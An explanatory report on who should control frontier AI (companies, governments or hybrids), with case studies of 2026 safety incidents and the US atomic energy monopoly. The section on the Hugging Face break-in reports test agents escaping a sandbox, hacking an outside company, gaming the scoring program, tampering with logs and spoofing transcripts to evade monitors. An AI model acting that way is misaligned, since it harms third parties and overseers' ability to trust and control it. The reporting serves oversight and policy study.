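# Private, State or Hybrid Control of Frontier AI

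## What private, state and hybrid control mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies or projects that build them. A single model can write, program, translate and plan across most subjects, whereas older AI programs mostly did one job. Someone has to decide whether to train a model, who may examine it, when to release it to the public, what people may do with it, and whether to keep it in service. In the United States, private companies have made nearly all of these decisions so far, but governments now want to take part in them.

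### Who builds frontier AI, and why governments want a say

The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and xAI. China also has private and half-private laboratories. There are few developers because training a frontier model is expensive. It means adjusting the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, over months of calculation on specialized chips. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. He writes that another jump of that size could come by 2030, with a data center that draws about 5 gigawatts, the demand of a city of a million people. He infers that a government would need to watch only five to ten very large companies to oversee frontier training, though this inference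 weakens if cheaper training methods arrive or if extra computation stops improving models.

The most obvious reason for governments to take an interest in frontier AI is that it can be dangerous. A model that finds software flaws can help people defend a network or break into it, and officials fear similar help with biological weapons. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too risky for general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations that look after critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a developer who makes this choice accepts that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch, and so accepts the central premise of state control. According to the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google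 disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into outside organizations during testing, and a Meta model did the same.

Governments also want the models for themselves. Reports in June 2026 suggested that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and an agency that relies on a model has good reason to want a guarantee that its supplier cannot take it away. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that no serious state wants its economy, defense and public services to depend entirely on private or foreign systems. Some developers also ask for the state's involvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should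 block dangerous AI* (2026).

### Five rights over a model

"Control" covers five separate powers, and whoever holds one of them need not hold the others.

The right to train is the power to decide whether to start building a model. Anthropic used this right in November 2026, when it postponed the first training stage of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

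The right to inspect is the right to access a model in order to test it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. President Trump widened this practice in June 2026 with an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*), though companies may decline.

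The right to release is the power to make a model available to the public. A company can do this by running the model on its own computers and selling access, or by publishing the weights so that anyone can copy them. Anthropic held this right alone when it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, a decision covered in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

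The right to set uses is the right to decide what customers may do with a model. Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits.

The right to stop is the power to halt a training run or withdraw a model already in service. It is the easiest of the five to lose, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can shut down all the copies.

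The rights also differ in strength. An inspector who cannot block a release can only try to persuade, or go public if the inspection terms allow it. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to control. The Cairo Review draws the same conclusion from the disputes of 2026. It treats nationalization as a question of custody, release authority, access and final decision rights, with outright seizure of a company at the extreme end of a scale.

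### Where a hybrid begins

Under private control, companies hold all five rights, subject only to general laws. Under state control, a government holds all five, usually because it owns the developer or runs its own project. None of the leading American developers works that way today, but Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors give up on them. Its economic argument is that a frontier model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so the developer has little time to earn the money back. Investors had not given up by November 2026, when Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

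Under hybrid control, a government and companies each hold some rights over particular models, or they run a project together. Laws that apply to all firms, such as competition law and product liability, do not make control hybrid, because a developer who complies with them still makes all five decisions itself. Control becomes hybrid when the state gains a say over a particular model, takes a share in the company, or helps to run the project.

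Belfield's staged plan for regulation would move from private to hybrid control in small steps. At first, a company only notifies the government that it is about to start a very large training run, and still makes the decision itself. Later, regulators might have to approve the run beforehand, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. At that point the state holds part of the right to train. Deployment follows a similar path, with companies first sharing their safety test results and perhaps eventually needing a regulator's authorization to deploy. By this definition, a drug company that needs a regulator's approval to sell a medicine is also under hybrid control, because the regulator can refuse.

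Some cases are borderline. Voluntary testing is a very weak form of hybrid control, because the company can withdraw the say it gives the state. A ministry that buys ordinary subscriptions is just a customer, but one whose contract lets it dictate how a model is used has a control right. A small shareholding without votes gives the state no such right, but it still counts as a hybrid here because a government that has invested in a company has a stake in the outcome when it uses its other powers.

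The term "hybrid" also covers two different arrangements, and the difference between them matters more than where the category's border lies. A company and a government that share the right to release a model could agree that a release needs both of them, which is called joint consent, or that each may release the model on its own authority.

| Company wants release | Government wants release | Outcome if both must agree | Outcome if either may act alone |
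|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Release | Release |
| Yes | No | No release | Release |
| No | Yes | No release | Release |
| No | No | No release | No release |

Officials could truthfully describe both arrangements as shared control, but when the parties disagree, joint consent leaves the decision to the more cautious one, while the other arrangement leaves it to the more reckless one. The value of joint consent depends on the two parties not making the same mistakes at the same time.

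If stopping a dangerous model requires two signatures, the party that wants to keep it running can block the other. A cautious designer would therefore require two signatures to release a model but only one to withdraw it. The drawback is that a government able to shut down a company's main product on its own could use that threat to win concessions on other matters.

### Soft nationalization

Hybrid control can develop without anyone designing it. Cheng and Katzke, two AI governance researchers, call this process soft nationalization. They distinguish it from total nationalization, which moves a private industry into full public ownership. Under soft nationalization, the owners keep their companies while the government adopts one policy measure after another, each giving it more influence over what the companies do.

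They list thirteen sets of levers, from mild to severe. A government could place liaison officers inside a company or appoint members of its board. It could require approval for large training runs, decide which customers may buy access, or require security clearances for researchers. It could also buy a minority stake, a special share that carries a veto, or the whole company. Most of these levers transfer part of one of the five rights from the company to the state.

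Cheng and Katzke expect this path because they think the US government puts technological and military superiority first, and so will not leave a strategically vital technology alone. But a takeover could lose the US its lead by removing the competition and incentives that produced it. It would also meet fierce legal and political resistance from companies worth more than a trillion dollars, whose AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business. If milder measures satisfy the security agencies, the government has no need to own anything, and total nationalization remains a last resort.

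Cheng and Katzke are forecasting American behavior, and they say they do not recommend any of the levers. Their three invented scenarios are also descriptive. In the mildest, foreign governments lure away American researchers, and the US government responds by restricting travel and placing liaisons in the laboratories. In the most severe, a biotechnology company's AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses, and the government buys the company.

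Critics raise two objections. One is that "nationalization" is too strong a word for contracts and inspections, which Cheng and Katzke concede for many of the individual levers. The more serious is that a government that came to see superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as an emergency would probably find a way around the legal and financial obstacles, so the prediction holds only while officials stay moderately worried. The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that soft nationalization was "already underway" in the United States. It expects the process to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation, which would be less orderly than a government choosing among levers.

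### The argument for sharing control, and the worry

The argument for hybrids joins four claims, and each can fail without the others.

The argument from legitimacy is that decisions affecting everybody should involve people whom the public can remove. Some survey evidence supports it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, compared support for different ways of regulating AI in China, the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. Across the four countries combined, respondents preferred rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation, whether governments or firms were in charge. Their least preferred option combined private authority, national solutions and a focus on innovation, which is roughly the American approach. Chinese respondents leaned most strongly toward government authority at the national level. But respondents were choosing between governments and technology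 firms, so the results are stronger evidence against private control than for shared control. Kalash argues that a limited public stake in the companies could address their own crisis of legitimacy by letting citizens share in the profits.

The security claim is about theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and foreign intelligence services are the hardest thieves to keep out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) uses a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. It estimates that companies could reach level 3, defense against moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year and level 4, defense against highly sophisticated ones, in two to three years through private investment. Level 5 generally takes many years of investment and a partnership with government. This estimate is a good reason for the state to help with guards, buildings and counterintelligence. It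 does not by itself show that the state should have a vote on training or release, because a company could accept the help and keep all five rights.

The reasons for keeping companies involved are competence and speed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* argues that the leading laboratories understand the technology they build better than regulators do, which may leave governments unprepared for sudden advances. On speed, The Cairo Review's discussion of China is relevant because Beijing could compel its laboratories far more easily than Washington could. A nationalized laboratory that lost its best researchers and answered mainly to bureaucrats could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, goes further in opposing state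 direction and places the current proposals in a long line of calls for political control that have followed every major technological revolution.

Hybrid control may combine the faults of private and state control. A company's investors reward early release, and a state that owns part of the company profits from it too. Kalash favors a passive public stake but warns that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firm barriers between those roles.

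Secrecy is a separate problem, because under the June 2026 order the government's early access to a model comes with classified benchmarking and confidentiality protections. Testers have good reason to hide a flaw that attackers could exploit, but the same protections could also hide a bad deal from the public.

The state can also coerce AI companies. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to change Anthropic's terms of service, and then declared the company a supply-chain risk. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard sees this as the start of a longer contest over how much the government can influence AI labs.

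The last worry is the loss of an independent check. When a company and the state are separate, a regulator can investigate the company, and the company can refuse the government or sue it. If they are partners, they have reasons to keep quiet about each other. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes another check, within the state. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values and interests, which limit what a president can make them do, and AI systems that did their work could remove that limit. A company with the right to decide how its AI is used might then be one of the few parties still able to refuse.

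### Three tests

Racing, misuse and power concentration are the tests for comparing private, state and hybrid control.

Racing means cutting safety or security work in order to stay ahead of a rival company or country. Amodei said in November 2026, as WPXI reported, that one American developer usually leads the next by a few months at most and that American developers' lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, so he called a six-week delay substantial. An arrangement does well on this test if a developer can slow down without losing the lead to a less careful rival. A single national project might end the race between American companies but make the race with China worse.

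Misuse means that outsiders, such as criminals, hostile states or thieves who have copied the weights, use a model to do harm. Power concentration means that the people who control a model use it to escape elections, courts, competitors or other checks. Spying on a population is misuse when a foreign service does it with a stolen model, and power concentration when the population's own government does it with a model it lawfully controls, in order to silence opponents. Companies can also concentrate power. The Council on Foreign Relations raises the possibility that AI firms could cut weaker states off from models or data in a dispute over taxes.

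The distinction matters because reducing one danger can increase the other. Locking the weights inside a military facility makes them harder to steal, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see what the operators are doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the same tradeoff in its ratings of different scenarios. It rates private development under light regulation as high risk for misuse and moderate risk for "bad lock-in", such as a lasting authoritarian regime. It rates a US national project as low risk for misuse and high risk for lock-in. It lists racing as a drawback of both, between companies under private development and between countries under a national project.

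These ratings are the judgment of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, who favor an international halt to frontier development. No one has measured the quantities behind the ratings. The researchers also rate the risk that humans lose control of AI as high in both scenarios, but the three tests capture that risk only indirectly, through the safety work that racing displaces. None of their four scenarios is a hybrid.

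### Why older cases come into it

Few arrangements for frontier AI have run long enough for anyone to judge them. President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on self-policing only in September 2026. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, its first deadlines are 31 December 2026 for the companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls.

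Other fields have longer records of government involvement. The United States ran atomic energy as a state monopoly after the Second World War, paid private firms to develop vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic, and obtained secret cooperation from telephone companies after the September 11 attacks. How well these cases apply to AI is disputed. Belfield finds the nuclear comparison appealing because frontier training, like producing nuclear material, depends on large, visible facilities and a few suppliers. Cheng and Katzke think an AI version of the Manhattan Project is unrealistic because the AI industry has more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. The older cases are therefore better evidence of how officials and companies treat each other when secrecy, urgency and public money are involved than of how quickly a government could take over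 an industry of this size.

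## Private control: the 2026 safety incidents and the companies' pauses

The AI industry is an example of private control, because American companies held nearly all of the five rights over their models in 2026. That year, several of their models broke into other organizations' computers during tests. The companies decided for themselves what to stop, for how long, and whom to tell.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

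Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it already sold, and the other was a research prototype that it did not intend to release. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that it ran such tests in a sandbox, a computing environment separate from its other systems and the public internet. It had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to learn everything the models could do. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks with software tools and without a person directing each step.

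The sandbox failed, and agents reached the public internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's working systems, where they obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company. OpenAI says they were trying to solve the test and went looking for its solutions at Hugging Face.

OpenAI then let outsiders study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on a total of six days at OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports their main findings, that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI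 had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

Greenblatt wrote that the agents found a cheat that worked on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with the logs. According to noze, about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofs. Spoofs make it harder to supervise agents by reading their transcripts. At least one agent took no part. A LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes its reasoning, which described another agent's activity as malicious.

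Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced a security incident on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials on July 20, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The discovery was partly luck, because the flagged activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on July 21, eight days after the attack ended.

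OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem sooner. In May, agents were already leaving each other notes in the internal service that supplied them with software. By May 26 some had used that service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed at around the same time. A monitoring alert on June 27 led on-call staff to the message board, but they advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July the agents' traffic knocked out the service, and responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down and blocked the weak points they had found. The cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

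OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incidents did not see at the time how much the agents' communication mattered. It conceded that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The government's new pre-release inspections would probably have missed them too, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the damage. An inspection shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it.

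### What outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI set the scope of their investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The May notes and the June alert fall outside that window. The public knows about them because OpenAI described them in its own report, which it published the same day as the investigation. OpenAI could also redact the investigators' text, though the investigators stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

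So it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of hiding the early warnings, but outsiders cannot tell whether there was anything else to find. A second LessWrong commenter, or perhaps the same one, called the terms of access extremely restrictive and objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such terms. The commenter compared them with the scrutiny of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. If companies will not accept that kind of scrutiny voluntarily, the commenter wrote, legislators should consider imposing it after any sufficiently severe incident.

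METR has called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it thinks investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Better still, they could remove parts of the training data and see how the behavior changes. Companies guard their training data closely from rivals, so it is hard to imagine one granting all of this access unless a law or a crisis left it little choice.

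### Breaches at other companies

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three real organizations during tests it had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests went back to April, which means the public learned of the earliest about three months after it took place. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

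OpenAI reviewed its models' earlier activity. By late October it had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These disclosures suggest that OpenAI was not trying to hide the matter. But many of the recipients presumably did not know anything had happened, and they depended on OpenAI to look for such activity, recognize it, and tell them.

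### What the companies stopped

OpenAI stopped the cyber test soon after the July alert. By July 25 it had halted all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. In August it suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, for the models it was preparing to deploy. That pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

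On September 20, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape from its research environments. Agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company patched the flaws and restarted training on October 1. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while also hiding from its monitors, which is a fairly narrow assurance.

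OpenAI resumed training three weeks before announcing it on October 23. No one outside the company had confirmed the repairs by then. On October 22, METR and Redwood had published a separate pilot review, in which they found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

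In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI found the fault before release, and it gave up a product rather than a couple of weeks of research.

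Anthropic's first, smaller response was to halt its external cyber tests and suspend its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It later postponed training its next model until January, the longest of the year's pauses.

### Why it is hard for one company to stop

Anthropic had already weakened its own promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document about the safeguards that must accompany more capable models, used to include a pledge to stop development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

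One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, which is when the new policy excuses Anthropic from pausing. Anthropic paused some of its work in August and again in November, though no pledge required it to. This is some evidence of good faith, but the next pause also depends on the company's discretion.

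The companies also have financial reasons not to pause. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on infrastructure and computing in the first half of 2026 and about another $5 billion in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Together, that is roughly two fifths of its $33.2 billion revenue over the same nine months. A company that spends on this scale needs new models to sell, and much of the expense continues when a training run stops.

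Some of Anthropic's shareholders can earn twice from a new training run, as owners and as suppliers. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes the November offering, which grew to about $93.5 billion once the banks had bought the extra shares reserved for them (Anthropic, 2026). A further $26 billion came from seven companies that mostly make chips or sell computing, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. Google also develops frontier models, so it is a rival too.

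The offering valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in it, worth almost $2 billion at the offer price. Revenue had grown by 1,300 percent in the first half of the year, and the price assumes much more growth. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it. The warning does not commit the company to slow down.

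OpenAI was competing for the same investors. Two sources told Reuters in October that it was hurrying to secure commitments ahead of Anthropic's listing, and one said it had told investors that growth accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. This fundraising push came within weeks of OpenAI pausing training and shelving Astra's successor.

None of this proves that either company cut safety work for financial reasons. Anthropic announced its longest delay in the same month as its share sale, when it had most reason to impress investors, and the shares sold above the planned price range. Still, extraordinary growth that year made it easier for the founders to accept a six-week delay. It is unclear whether a company with falling revenue and public shareholders would do the same.

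### The calls for outside coordination

Some employees of frontier AI companies have concluded that the companies cannot solve this alone. In July 2026 over 1,300 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, they asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research (AI systems doing the work that produces better AI systems) through international coordination. When akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* on July 28, it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow this research if necessary, which no single company can arrange, but they did not ask for an immediate halt.

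Amodei came to a similar view in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also admitted that less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

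Amodei's plan has three steps, the first of which a company can take alone. Each developer would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check its practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

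He also needs the government because some useful forms of coordination are, in his words, "legally challenging". Competition law is the obvious obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to hold back their products looks much like a cartel. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime.

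The other companies quickly agreed. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators the same kind of access, and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Within weeks the White House had its accord on self-policing. But the two governments that matter most for a slowdown opposed one. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed it as a Cold War playbook.

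Alberto also notes the suspicion that the essay was marketing ahead of the share sale, though he prefers to take Amodei's worries at face value. The timing is suspicious, but a warning that his own industry's products could wreck the internet would be unusual marketing. The practical way to judge the essay is by what Anthropic did afterwards.

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. He still opposed a full pause, which he thinks would be infeasible and would hand the lead to authoritarian states. As its own first step, Anthropic promised not to use any model that advances the frontier for research into more capable AI until 14 days after training it.

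Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so small that he could hardly put his reaction into words. Even if six more generations of Claude come before a dangerous takeoff, which he considers optimistic, the waiting periods would add up to only twelve weeks. Amodei also believes that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic has to race in order to lead, which pushes its rivals to race as well. That is a poor trade-off if even the best practices in the industry are badly inadequate, as thezvi thinks they are.

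### Fast to stop, free to choose

The main advantage of private control in 2026 was speed. OpenAI shut down its test within about a day of the July alert and its prototype within a week, and no legislature could have matched that. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In Illinois, for example, the governor signed a law on July 6, two days before the agents escaped, that will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits, but not until January 1, 2028.

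The comparison makes the companies look a little better than they should because it counts from the July alert. OpenAI's staff first saw agents on the internet without permission around May 26, eight weeks before the company stopped the test for good. In between, employees who had the authority to halt the test looked at the evidence and let it continue. A law would not have made them more perceptive. But an outside inspector with no test results to deliver might have been more suspicious, and a duty to report the June alert would at least have brought it to someone else's attention.

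The companies also set the terms of their own pauses. OpenAI chose which dates investigators could examine, judged its own repairs good enough to restart training, and told the public three weeks later. Anthropic rewrote the policy that said when it would pause. These choices may all have been reasonable, but nobody outside the companies could overrule them.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic's longest is also a matter of weeks, while Amodei measures the lead in months. The pauses were expensive, but they were probably too short to lose a company its place. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that companies will stop for a few weeks after an alarming failure, but much weaker evidence that a company would stop for as long as a serious problem took to fix, even if a rival overtook it in the meantime.

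### Private governance

One response is to keep private control but improve its oversight. The best-known proposal of this kind is *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the American policy analyst Dean Ball. A government would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. A certifier that neglected its duties could lose its license.

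Ball's scheme mixes public and private elements, but it would leave developers with all five control rights, because the government would decide who may certify and have no say over any particular model. The scheme is attractive because specialist bodies could revise their standards as quickly as the technology changes and pay for staff whom a government agency would struggle to hire. A state that never holds the models also has less opportunity to abuse them.

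Parts of such a system already exist. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Its founding framework defines four levels of assurance, based on how much an audit can establish, and argues that a credible audit depends on deep and secure access to unpublished company information. AVERI supported the Illinois law, which will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their audits. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits signatory companies to giving qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.

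The protection in Ball's bargain covers misuse by customers. No customer was involved in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI would still have had to answer for what its own agents did, which seems right. Ball's certifiers would have made a difference only if their standards covered internal tests and someone from outside had been reading the alerts in June. A certifier that checked finished products once a year would have missed the incident.

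Incentives are the harder problem. Developers would choose their certifier, and a certifier that depends on their fees has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were with the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball relies on the threat of losing the license to prevent this, so the scheme depends on whether the officials overseeing certifiers understand frontier AI well enough to recognize a lenient audit. Amodei's embedded evaluators raise a similar problem. He cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and the bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

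## State control: the atomic monopoly and plans for one government AI project

As far as outsiders can tell, no government has held all five control rights over a frontier model. The closest completed precedent is atomic energy in the United States. The federal government took over nearly all of it in 1946, let private companies own power reactors from 1954, and abolished the agency in charge in 1974.

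### What the 1946 law reserved to the state

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* moved the U.S. atomic bomb project from the army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The president chose its five commissioners with the Senate's consent. A committee of army and navy representatives advised them on weapons, and if it objected to a decision, the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy could take the dispute to the president.

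The law left very little in private hands. Only the AEC could own plants able to make a bomb's worth of fissionable material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains a chain reaction) within a reasonable time. It also owned all the material, and paid compensation for any that a private laboratory had lawfully made. Congress revoked patents on inventions that were useful only for weapons or for producing the material. A company needed a license to use atomic energy commercially, and the AEC could not grant one until 90 days after it had reported to Congress on the likely social, economic and international effects.

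Each of the five control rights over an AI model has a rough counterpart in this law, and the state held all of them. The president decided at least once a year how much fissionable material to produce, and the AEC needed his express consent, renewed every year, to build bombs. AEC staff inspected the work. The AEC chose who received material and for what purpose, and it had to take the material back from anyone who broke its safety rules or used it for an undeclared purpose. It could take material back because a piece of uranium, unlike published model weights, can be in only one place.

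The government hired contractors to run the plants, though. General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide operated uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Production contracts had to allow frequent inspections and require contractors to follow the AEC's safety and security rules, and contractors needed permission to subcontract any of the work. They supplied skill and management but had no say over what the plants made or who received it. A government could treat an AI company the same way. The company would lose all five rights, but its engineers might still work for it in the same offices.

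### What secrecy protected and what it hid

Congress made secrecy the default. "Restricted data" covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using it to generate power, unless the AEC decided publication would do no harm. Lawyers later called such information "born secret" because it was secret from the moment somebody thought of it. Anyone who disclosed it to injure the United States could face life imprisonment, or death if the jury recommended it. Contractors could not let employees see restricted data until the FBI had investigated their character, associations and loyalty.

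The monopoly succeeded as a weapons program. Buck, a government historian, writes that the AEC's early focus on military work produced sophisticated weapons and a fleet of nuclear submarines and surface ships, and that its research led to new uses in medicine and industry. According to declassified government figures, the United States had 9 nuclear weapons in 1946, 299 in 1950, 18,638 in 1960 and a peak of 31,255 in 1967.

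Those figures also reflect an arms race. The monopoly kept American companies from racing each other to build bombs, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies inside the wartime project, and the United States responded by building more. Competition also arose within the monopoly in 1952, when the AEC opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to spur on Los Alamos.

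Experts inside the system could object, though usually not in public. In October 1949 the AEC's General Advisory Committee, a civilian panel chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1954 the AEC revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges against him. An expert who loses a clearance can hardly take part in the debate when most of the important facts are secret.

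Secrecy also hid harm from the public. In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and it spread radioactive ash over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Much of the world learned what fallout could do when the boat returned home with 23 sick men. In Utah, ranchers had lost more than 4,000 sheep in 1953 after tests in neighboring Nevada. The AEC denied that fallout was to blame, and a federal judge accepted its account in 1956. In 1982 the same judge concluded that officials had deceived his court, but an appeals court overruled him.

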